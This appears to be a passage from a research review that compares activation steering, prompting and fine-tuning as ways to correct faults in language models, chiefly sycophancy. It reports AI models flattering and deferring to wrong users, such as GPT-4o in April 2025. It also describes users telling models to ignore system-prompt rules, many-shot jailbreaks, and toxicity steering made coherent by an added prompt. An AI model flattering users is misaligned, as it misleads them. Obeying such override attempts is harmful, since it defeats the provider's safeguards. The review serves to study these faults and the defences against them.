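| Difference-in-means | Adds the average difference between activations | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of one SAE feature | 0.165 |

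Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24. Wu and colleagues call their results sobering evidence of the current limits of steering.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference-in-means did best, slightly ahead of asking a language model. But a direction that reliably detects a concept may still work poorly for making a model produce it. Increasing the steering strength didn't solve this, because stronger steering always made replies less relevant to the request.

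Wu and colleagues list LoReFT with the fine-tuning baselines, but it edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is a trained form of steering. Counted that way, the best steering method came second and beat LoRA, although later tuning raised LoRA's score on the smaller model, so 0.615 is not the best that fine-tuning can do. The version of difference-in-means that Wu and colleagues tested may also be weak, because it averages activations over whole texts, which gave the poorer vectors in Ye and colleagues' tests. Neither the reclassification nor the weak baseline closes the gap with prompting on the larger model, where LoReFT scored about 0.77 and prompting about 1.07.

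### Better training and better labels

Several of the same researchers then tried to improve on their own results. In Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, they suggest that earlier vectors did badly because their training ignored human preferences, which play a large part in the training of chatbots. The earlier vectors had learned only to make certain example texts more likely. The new method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learns from pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without (y⁻). While the vector is switched on, training tries to increase the quantity

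Δ = (β / length of y⁺) · log p(y⁺) − (1 / length of y⁻) · log p(y⁻)

Here p is the probability that the steered model assigns to a response, and dividing by length stops long responses from counting for more. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the response with the concept is very unlikely under the unsteered model, as with a reply about programming that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge.

RePS also trains the same vector to suppress the concept. It removes any positive component along the vector from the activations, which is the same as activation capping with a maximum of zero, and trains the model to prefer the response without the concept. After training, an engineer can add the vector to bring out the concept or subtract it to suppress the concept. In the suppression tests, the requests try to draw the concept out, and the graders reverse the concept score so that a reply without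 the concept gets 2.

The table compares prompting with the RePS vector on four models. For the two Gemma 2 models, it uses the layer where the vector did better.

| Task and method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept: prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Adding a concept: RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Suppressing a concept: prompt | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
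| Suppressing a concept: RePS vector | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

The vector scores 0.892 on the 9-billion-parameter model, a large improvement on the 0.322 that difference-in-means scores at the same layer. But it scores higher than the prompt only on the smallest model, and only at adding concepts. On that task, it trails the prompt by 0.18 on the 9-billion-parameter model and by 0.28 on the 27-billion-parameter one, though the two larger models were tested with fewer concepts and longer answers, so the scores are not strictly comparable across models. The prompt does better on all four models at suppressing concepts, which is closer to what a correction has to do.

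Steering can outperform prompting when users try to defeat the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts, and had users tell the model to ignore them. On Gemma 3 27B, the steering vector scored 0.734, against 0.275 for a system prompt in its usual place before the user's message. The system prompt did even worse when placed after the message. Under an attack with many examples of broken rules, however, the vector only matched a system prompt placed after the user's message. This is still the study's best evidence in favour of steering, but it only covers cases where users try to override an instruction. A user who wants flattery may well tell a chatbot to drop its reserve, but much sycophancy occurs without any such attempt.

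Jørgensen and Hansen defend steering with SAE features, the method that finished lowest in the AxBench table. The method requires knowing what each feature represents, and Wu and colleagues had relied on labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum, chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and tested them on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

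The full title of their paper says that SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines, but the result is more modest. Features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had reached only about 0.6 on that model. Prompting still scored higher, and its score rose too, probably because concepts like "baseball" are easier than many in the original catalogue. The LoRA figure comes from the original, harder concepts, so LoRA might also have done better with the new ones. A provider also can't select only the clearest features, because it has to correct the fault that users have found, whether or not a well-labelled feature exists for it.

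### Vectors that imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the strength of prompting. A prompt also works by changing activations, so they measured those changes. They had a model write a reply under an instruction to show some trait, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave the shift that the instruction causes at each token.

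This shift was very uneven. When a small Llama model followed an instruction to be sycophantic, the instruction changed some activations a great deal and others hardly at all. The largest shifts came at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the reply could become sycophantic or not. A constant vector therefore pushes too hard at most tokens or too little at the ones that matter.

Their method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a separate strength for every token:

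h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(h · w + b, 0)

The vector v gives the steering direction, as before. The trained vector w and number b set the steering strength for each token based on its activation, and the strength can be zero. Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the instruction produces. In the all-layer version, each layer has its own v, w and b. For the sycophancy trait, this version matched the original instruction's activations in the later layers more closely than a reworded instruction with the same meaning did.

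PSR was the first of these replies to beat the AxBench prompt on both Gemma 2 models. Its all-layer version scored 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger, although its answers on the smaller model were less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three other models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They set the steering strength so that steered text was as coherent as prompted text, then scored how strongly each showed the trait, out of 100. PSR beat the prompt by 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen 2.5 7B and by about one point on two Llama models. A difference-in-means vector in a single layer scored only about 29 to 35, which suggests that much of the weakness in the early steering results came from using the simplest methods.

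PSR did less well than prompting on precise format instructions. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the prompt produced the requested format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best PSR version. A single direction cannot distinguish "write two sections" from "write three sections". Combining a prompt with a single-layer PSR vector raised the success rate to 93.1%.

These results show that a vector can beat a prompt, but PSR learns by copying a prompt, so somebody must first write one that works. That limits the gain for a provider, who has nothing good to copy if no prompt gets a model to be candid, and can simply use the prompt if one does. PSR could still help when a prompt works only some of the time. Heyman and Vandeputte discard the examples in which the prompt failed and train the vector on the rest, so the vector may succeed more often than the prompt did.

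### Prompting and steering together

A provider can use prompting and steering together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested prompts, steering vectors and both at once on a practical task, summarizing chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They tried to change a summary's topic, sentiment, reading difficulty or toxicity, and built each difference-in-means steering vector from 100 contrasting pairs.

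On the smaller models, steering had a stronger effect than prompting. Summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic view raised this to 0.27, and steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79. On larger models the two methods had about the same effect, because the effect of prompting grew more with model size.

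Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, whereas steering harmed it in two stages as the strength increased. First the models invented facts that fitted the intended tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more worrying when steering is used as a correction, because the text still reads well. A vector against flattery could conceivably lead a model to invent faults in a user's work, although Braun and colleagues did not test this. Larger models tolerated more steering before their summaries got worse.

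Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control, and the best balance between control and quality at moderate steering strengths. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, shifting sentiment by half a point took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. A provider could therefore keep the prompt and add a weak vector where the prompt falls short. But at high strengths, the combination harmed quality more than steering alone did.

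The same synergy can make models less safe. When Braun and colleagues steered models with a vector for toxicity, it had almost no effect at moderate strengths, because the models' safety training counteracted it, and at high strengths it mostly produced loops of toxic words. When they also prompted the models for toxicity, the models wrote coherent toxic summaries at moderate strengths.

### SteerScope

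AxBench measures only whether a reply contains the concept, stays relevant and reads fluently. A method could do well on all three and still make the model worse at mathematics or more likely to help with a crime. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) checks for such changes with a wider set of tests called SteerScope. The paper compares 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench.

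SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the concept score from AxBench, and three cover how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training examples. The other eleven are for side effects:

- relevance and fluency, graded as in AxBench
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the following of precise instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
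- the share of harmful requests that succeed, and the share of harmless ones that the model refuses

Yang and colleagues combine these eleven measures by taking the loss on each compared with the unsteered model, dividing it by the length of its scale, and averaging the results. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on the two-point scale counts as 0.1, and so does a fall in knowledge from 70% to 60%. Improvements count as negative losses. A composite of 0.12 means the model lost, on average, 12% of the scale.

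On either model, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects. All-layer PSR came closest to being an exception. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite loss of 0.12. In a separate comparison on 50 concepts, PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 points and the prompt by 1.08, but PSR lowered relevance by 0.20 points and the prompt by only 0.04. PSR still scores higher overall on AxBench in this comparison, because the stronger concept outweighs the lost relevance.

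However, some of the vectors expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt ever did. Most vectors had an adjustable strength, while the prompt had only one setting. A provider that needs a very strong effect might accept the damage. Trained methods, such as PSR, generally offered a better trade-off between strength and damage than methods that only average activations or pick out an existing feature.

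The choice of weights for the eleven measures hardly affects the result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any rival beat the prompt on both the concept and the composite. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws on each model produced no such rival. When nearly all the weight fell on a few measures, that figure dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. So a provider that cares about only one or two abilities could find a vector that suits it better than the prompt.

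The wording of the prompt mattered too. The main baseline used instructions that a language model had written for each concept. A second baseline used one fixed sentence, which told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. On the 9-billion-parameter model, this sentence raised the concept score by 1.45, more than PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51 points. A careless prompt can do as much harm as a vector, so the case for prompting applies only to carefully written prompts.

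Prompting also has an advantage soon after a fault appears, when a provider has few examples of it. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, PSR improved the overall score on the larger model by 0.91, less than the 1.06 from the prompt, which needs no examples. Difference-in-means kept a larger share of its full effect with little data, but that full effect was small.

Yang and colleagues trained each method on English examples and measured how much of its overall gain survived in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting kept all of its gain, LoRA and all-layer PSR each kept 92%, and difference-in-means kept only 46%. The concept itself carried over well, even with difference-in-means, but that method's damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled in the other languages. A provider that tested such a vector only in English could easily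 miss this harm.

The gap almost disappeared on the 9-billion-parameter model, where difference-in-means kept 0.88, prompting 0.95 and PSR 0.96. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Most of the methods steered both models at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger. In AxBench, difference-in-means had done better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20, so SteerScope probably tested it at a poor layer in that model.

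Both benchmarks use the language model GPT-4o-mini to grade concept, relevance and fluency. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered texts, and the model's grades correlated with theirs (0.58) about as well as their ratings correlated with each other (0.57). Correlations at this level mean that single grades are rough, although averages over thousands of replies are steadier. The grader can also be too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that plainly contained the concept but scored 0 for it.

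### Adding a topic and removing a fault

In most of these tests, the model has to add something that doesn't belong in the answer, whereas a correction has to remove something the model does by default. This difference could favour either method. Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a reply about programming raises the concept score but makes the reply less relevant, so the AxBench formula lowers the scores of steering vectors for a conflict that a correction may not involve. Removing flattery, for example, can make an answer more relevant. A prompt against sycophancy has to counteract the model's training, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, while a prompt that adds a topic only has to get the model to follow an instruction.

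Of these experiments, the suppression test in the RePS study is the closest to a correction, and prompting did better than steering on every model there unless users attacked the prompt. But the concepts in that test were again mostly topics that the models would rarely have raised without requests designed to elicit them. Similarly, Braun and colleagues could not tell whether subtracting the toxicity vector made summaries less toxic, because the summaries contained almost no toxicity in the first place. A fair test of a correction needs a model that has the fault. Heyman and Vandeputte did study sycophancy, but their comparison with prompting measured how well each method could induce it. Experiments that compare an anti-sycophancy system prompt with a vector are therefore better evidence on this point than any of these general benchmarks.

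The models tested are also a weak guide to the systems most people use. AxBench and SteerScope use only two Gemma 2 models from 2024, and the largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion weights. Larger models improved the results of prompting more than those of steering in AxBench and in the summaries, so prompting may have a larger lead in the strongest deployed models. But the attacks in the RePS study also worked better on larger models. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions well will also follow a user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

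## The case for changing the weights instead

A correction trained into the weights leaves no written instruction for users to override and adds nothing for the provider to run. It also changes the source of the fault, which for GPT-4o's flattery was the weights. On this view, steering is unnecessary for anyone who can retrain the model. The engineer Sean Goedecke calls it a "middle class" idea, because large AI companies can train a model to behave as they want and ordinary users have no access to the activations.

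Training can also make more use of examples than steering can. A difference-in-means vector is an average, so examples after the first hundred or so pairs barely change it, and at a fixed strength it shifts every activation by the same amount. But to avoid sycophancy, a model has to disagree with a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and agree with one who says that it is Canberra. A constant vector against agreement pushes the model the same way in both cases, while training on thousands of cases of each kind can teach the model to respond to them differently.

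However, training is slower and more expensive than making a steering vector, and it can introduce new faults, as it did in April 2025. Some researchers also claim that a vector corrects a model better than fine-tuning on the same examples.

### The 2023 dispute over Llama 2

In a 2023 blog post about CAA, Alex Turner, who had led the earlier work on activation addition, claimed that adding a sycophancy vector changed how sycophantic Llama 2 was more than fine-tuning or example answers in the prompt did. Turner also claimed that the effects of the three methods added up.

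To compare steering with fine-tuning, the researchers used the same multiple-choice questions to build the vector and to train two copies of the 7-billion-weight model, one to pick the sycophantic letter and the other to pick the non-sycophantic letter. Training could change only layer 15, the layer where they added the vector for steering. Both copies then chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions. The main test used open questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and another language model, Claude 2, judged which answers were sycophantic.

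| Share of sycophantic answers | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not trained further | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Trained against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The vector was clearly better at making the model more sycophantic. It raised the sycophancy rate by 14 percentage points, fine-tuning raised it by 4.5, and the two together raised it by 24.5. But a provider wants to reduce sycophancy, and the methods were about equally good at that. The vector lowered the rate from 8% to 1%, while fine-tuning and the combination each lowered it to 2%. Turner acknowledges that these rates are too low to show whether the effects of the two methods add up.

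Turner's explanation for the difference is that fine-tuning on letters teaches the model little once it reliably picks the intended letter. This training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the intended letter, and the gradient on that letter's score is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5. CAA compares the model's activations after each of the two letters, and these can still differ in useful ways even when the model always picks the intended letter.

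Critics objected that this is a weakness of training on single letters, and that a company that wanted candid answers would train on whole answers. The published version of the study supports the objection. Panickssery and colleagues report that training on the sycophancy letters did not carry over to open questions, whereas steering carried over for all seven behaviours they tested. They also found that steering added to the effect of fine-tuning in both directions for only three of the seven. Adding the refusal vector to a model trained to refuse made it refuse less.

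The blog post also compared steering with weak prompts. They contained a few example answers, and a model can hardly tell from an ordinary candid answer that it is meant to show the absence of flattery. Panickssery and colleagues switched to system prompts that asked for each behaviour or its opposite. On the 13-billion-weight model, a prompt against corrigibility lowered the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.53, subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45, and doing both lowered it to 0.32. For sycophancy, the prompt lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.55. Adding the vector should have raised the probability but also lowered it, to 0.60. These changes are too small and inconsistent to be good evidence of control over sycophancy.

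### Comparisons with better training

Stickland and colleagues gave fine-tuning a fairer test in 2024. They used the same pairs of harmful and harmless responses to build a steering vector and to train a LoRA add-on with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one whole response to another. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general quality. The add-on reduced jailbreaks more than steering did and lowered quality far less. LoRA also scored well above a difference-in-means vector in AxBench.

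Steering does better when examples are scarce. *Don't Lose Focus*, a 2026 paper on steering the attention step, compares its method with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Steering had a larger effect at every data size tested. LoRA also did more damage to the model's general abilities as the number of examples grew, while the steered model stayed close to the original. Mixing in ordinary conversations, as Stickland and colleagues did, might have limited that damage. The paper presents the test as a case study of small data sets, not as a full comparison with fine-tuning.

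Small design choices can also favour one side. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA on 11 tasks with little data. It limits LoRA to its smallest size and gives the steering methods a second set of examples, used to extract their vectors, that the fine-tuning methods do not use. This is reasonable for comparing methods of equal size, but a provider has no reason to limit its own training this way.

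### Writing a steering vector into the weights

The two sides are arguing over a boundary that is partly a matter of bookkeeping. A layer's last step adds its output to the residual stream. Let h be the stream before that step, z the numbers that the layer has computed internally, and W the matrix of weights that turns z into the output. Many models also have a bias b, a list of learned numbers that the layer adds to its output for every token, whatever the text. Then

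h′ = h + Wz + b

Steering after this layer adds αv:

h′ = h + Wz + b + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

An engineer can therefore replace the bias b with b + αv, save the model and delete the steering code. The earlier toy correction for sycophancy added (−0.9, −1.2, 0) to the activation. If the layer's bias was (0.1, 0, 0), the new bias is (−0.8, −1.2, 0), and the model computes the same numbers as with steering. If the layer has no bias, the engineer can add one.

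Turner describes CAA as a change to one bias term that adds no computation when the model runs, so constant steering is a special case of changing the weights. Training could in principle produce the same bias. The 2023 experiment therefore shows only that one kind of training, on one kind of data, did not produce it. It doesn't show that steering can do something that changing the weights can't.

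Writing the vector into the weights gives up some of steering's flexibility. The provider can no longer vary the strength between requests, and the bias also acts on the user's prompt, whereas CAA steers only the tokens after the prompt. The engineer can still easily undo the change by subtracting the same vector.

Some forms of steering that depend on the input can go into the weights too. *WAQS* (2026) does this with a quadratic probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a formula such as h·Qh + q·h, where Q is a symmetric matrix and q a vector. The direction in which the score rises fastest is 2Qh + q, so a steering step of size η gives

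h′ = h + η(2Qh + q) = (I + 2ηQ)h + ηq

Here I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged. The result is a matrix times h plus a constant, so an engineer can merge it into the model's existing weights. Capping and conditional steering switch on at a threshold. One matrix and one constant cannot reproduce that behavior, so these methods need extra code or components.

An engineer can also take the difference between two sets of weights, much as CAA takes the difference between activations. Task arithmetic, which *WAQS* describes among its predecessors, subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then adds or subtracts this difference to strengthen or weaken what the fine-tuning taught. For example, a provider could train a copy of its model to flatter and subtract the resulting weight change from the deployed model. This change can affect different inputs differently, unlike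 a constant vector, because the layer multiplies it by z, but the provider has to train the copy first.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A widely publicised result from November 2026 shows how easy it is to mistake steering for something else. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, at mathematics without conventional training. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers called the approach "weight-space programming".

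The small model's main fault was reasoning in circles. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra dealt with this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then ran the model on all eight texts, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the two averages. The result, scaled to length 1, is an ordinary difference-in-means vector v for looping.

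Astra then used v to edit the output matrix W in layers 15 and 19. Each column wⱼ of this matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to one of the numbers in z. Astra changed a column by the rule

wⱼ ← wⱼ − α(v·wⱼ)v

The term v·wⱼ measures how far the column pushes the model towards looping. If it is 0.5, then α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 6 turns it into 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −2.5, so the column now pushes the other way. If Astra applies the rule to every column, the layer's output becomes

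Wz − α(v·Wz)v

This has the form of a steering formula whose strength varies from token to token. The correction grows as the layer's output points more towards looping, and it is zero when the output has no component along v. On practice problems, editing every column raised accuracy from about 9% to 33% with α = 1 and to 48% with α = 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Astra's final choice was α = 6 on the 64 most relevant columns in each layer, which gave 55%.

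Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. In general form, such an edit makes the layer add

(g·z)v

to the residual stream, where g is a "sensing vector" that sets how hard to push for each token. In Astra's edit, g follows from v and the existing weights. Wang and colleagues trained g instead and got a more effective correction along the same direction. This is close to Prompt Steering Replacement, which also learns how strongly to steer each token. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's own looping answers would have done.

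Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, also explored the boundary between steering and retraining, but started with the weights, training the Qwen model on its own correct answers. The training could change only the weights to which it was most sensitive, between 140 and 139,750 of them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the MATH-500 score rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The changes were concentrated on weights that multiply a nearly constant number, so their effect was also nearly constant. The training had in effect added bias terms, which the model lacks. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

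With the longer limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction and Syed's half-strength edit scored 46.7%. Combining the two raised the score to 62.2%, so a constant push and one that depends on context can complement each other, at least for this fault.

How much of a normal training run's effect a few constant vectors can reproduce probably depends on what the training teaches. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tests this on models that generate images and video. Steering vectors recovered much of what reinforcement learning added, and on three of the models a LoRA add-on of the same size had no detectable advantage. But when supervised fine-tuning taught a model to depict six fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA add-on of the same size recovered more. GPT-4o's flattery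 came largely from reinforcement learning, so a vector might capture much of it, but image models are weak evidence about a chatbot.

Astra's edit also shows a risk of permanent corrections, which stay in place even when the model has little need of them. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the Qwen model loops mainly in its "thinking" mode, which its makers leave off by default. With that mode off, the unedited model already scores 44 to 52% on MATH-500 at the same token limit. In an independent replication with thinking off, the edit lowered scores by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 points on an instruction-following test. The provider of a steered model could switch the vector off whenever thinking is off.

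The result also does not show that an AI system can find and remove any fault by reading weights. Astra's attempt on a small Gemma 3 model that rarely loops raised the model's mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python code and ran the Qwen model on up to 50 batches of problems, much as a human engineer would. In another experiment in the same series, Astra failed to pick out a sycophantic version of the Gemma model by analysing it without running it, but succeeded in all three tests once it could see the model's attention patterns. Flattery often takes more judgement to identify in a model's output than looping, which is easy to recognise.

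### Training a model to tolerate steering

A provider can also use fine-tuning to make later steering less harmful. Stickland and colleagues did this when they trained Llama 2 to keep its original answers to ordinary requests under steering, an early method called KL-then-steer (KTS). The training minimises the average, over requests and random vectors v, of

D(pᵥ ‖ p₀) = Σ pᵥ(t) · log(pᵥ(t) / p₀(t))

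The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, where p₀ is the probability the original model gives t without steering, and pᵥ is the probability the model in training gives t with v added. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

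Stickland and colleagues made a new vector for each batch of requests. They picked a concept such as crime or anger, choosing only from concepts whose vectors had produced harmful answers in early tests. They paired five to ten sentences about it with sentences on a harmless subject such as tennis, and averaged the differences in activations. Then they multiplied the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, up to a fixed maximum. About one batch in eight had no vector, which helped preserve the model's normal quality. They trained a LoRA add-on of rank 128, meaning that the change to each adapted matrix can combine up to 128 independent directions, whereas Astra's edit of a layer used one. The run used 200,000 ordinary chat examples and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 50 minutes for their DPO training.

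Taken to its limit, this training would produce a model that ignores steering. Stickland and colleagues found that vectors still worked on jailbreaks, which they attribute to the training data containing only ordinary requests. That explanation is less reassuring for sycophancy, because a user who is wrong and wants agreement often sends a message that looks ordinary.

In the jailbreak tests, KTS helped mainly by preserving the quality of the model's answers. Steering the prepared model at medium strength lowered the attack success rate from 20.3% to 17.7%, and the model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.53 for the original model without steering. The original model needed stronger steering to get the same protection, which lowered its MT-Bench score by nearly two points. The paper's headline figure, a 44% cut in jailbreaks, is for KTS combined with the DPO add-on. In the detailed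 results, this combination cut the attack success rate by about a third, to 13.5%, with the standard add-on and by nearly half, to 10.6%, with the smallest kind.

Stickland and colleagues then used the same prepared model against sycophancy, although its training had included no sycophancy vectors. They built a new vector from 40 examples and tested it on TruthfulQA questions, each with a randomly chosen answer added as the user's suggestion. The table shows how often each model picked the suggested answer and how often it picked the correct one.

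| Model | Steering strength | Picks the user's answer | Picks the correct answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| With a system prompt | 0 | 56% | 34% | 6.45 |
| With a system prompt | −1 | 18% | 32% | 6.33 |
| With a system prompt | −1.5 | 9% | 23% | 6.10 |
| KTS | 0 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
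| KTS | −1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| KTS | −1.5 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

The prepared model did better than the original at both strengths, and at −1 it lost almost nothing on MT-Bench. The least sycophantic setting in the table, which combined the system prompt with a strength of −1.5, was one of the worst corrections because the model avoided the user's answer without getting better at finding the correct one. It picked the user's answer only 9% of the time and the correct one 23% of the time, so at least 68% of its answers were neither.

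These results favour steering over one system prompt on a 7-billion-weight model from 2023. They don't settle whether a provider should steer or train, because Stickland and colleagues never trained a model against sycophancy for comparison. They trained their DPO add-on only for harmlessness.

Several later methods, including Reference-free Preference Steering and Prompt Steering Replacement, train the steering vector and leave the model's weights unchanged. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* applies reinforcement learning to the steering vectors of an image model with frozen weights. The trained vectors improved the model more than conventional reinforcement learning on its weights did. If the same held for chatbots, a provider could use its full training data and reward signals to make a correction and still be able to switch that correction off.

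### Steering during training

Engineers can also steer a model during fine-tuning to keep it from learning a fault in the training data. For example, if the training answers flatter the user, fitting them might require a shift of 1.0 along the sycophancy direction. Without steering, training changes the weights until the model produces this shift itself. If engineers add a sycophancy vector with a strength of 1.0 during training, the model can fit the answers without that change, so there is little pressure on the weights to produce the shift. Removing the vector after training should then remove the shift too. In KTS, by contrast, the weights learn to cancel the vector because the training target is the original model's behaviour rather than the flattering data.

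In this idealised case, the vector's strength has to match the fault. If the vector supplies only 0.6, the weights learn the remaining 0.4 and the finished model still flatters. If it supplies 1.5, the weights learn −0.5 and the finished model is more contrary than before training. The engineers also have to know which fault to expect. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released its April 2025 update, so it would have had no particular reason to choose that vector.

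## How well steering reduces sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least three behaviours. A model may echo an opinion the user has just stated. It may give a correct answer and then drop it when the user objects. Or it may praise the user whatever they wrote, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Most steering studies measure only one of these, so a good result may be weak evidence that steering reduces the other two.

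### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether different sycophantic behaviours share a mechanism. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference. Then they had a user claim an answer. They counted repeating a wrong claim as sycophantic agreement and repeating a right one as genuine agreement. They counted exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic praise whether the claim was right or wrong. A model that tells a user "You are brilliant" and then agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 shows both sycophantic behaviours.

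In one study, researchers made difference-in-means vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using prompts about simple arithmetic and plain facts. They worked mainly with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the early layers, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07, nearly a right angle, by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise vector was nearly at right angles to both in every layer.

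The vectors for sycophantic agreement, praise and genuine agreement are at right angles to one another, so each should affect its own behavior separately. In tests, strengthening sycophantic agreement hardly affected praise or genuine agreement, and strengthening either of those hardly affected sycophantic agreement. A provider that subtracts a vector for sycophantic agreement could therefore find that its chatbot still flatters people.

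However, the unsteered model almost never gave in on these easy questions, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered it towards sycophantic agreement and praise rather than testing a correction. They could raise each behaviour separately, but this doesn't prove that an engineer could remove one from a model that already has it.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) divides agreement further, into deference about facts and deference about opinions. If a model represents these differently, a steering vector made from political opinions may do little to stop it from agreeing with a user who is wrong about chemistry.

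### Why disagreeing more is not enough

A model that changes its answer after hearing from the user isn't necessarily sycophantic. As *BASIL* (2025) points out, the user's view may be evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. A user who is right 70% of the time then says B. The probability of B becomes

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.61

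and the model should switch. A test that counts every switch would call this sycophancy. Counting only switches from right to wrong answers is safer, but it works only where there is a known right answer.

Tests can also miss the opposite fault, in which a model disagrees with users too readily. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checks for this by presenting both sides of each topic to Llama 3 8B. For example, some users say that cats are better than dogs, and others say the reverse. A model that agrees with both is deferring to them, but one that agrees with only one side may have a preference. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so its agreement may reflect a preference rather than sycophancy.

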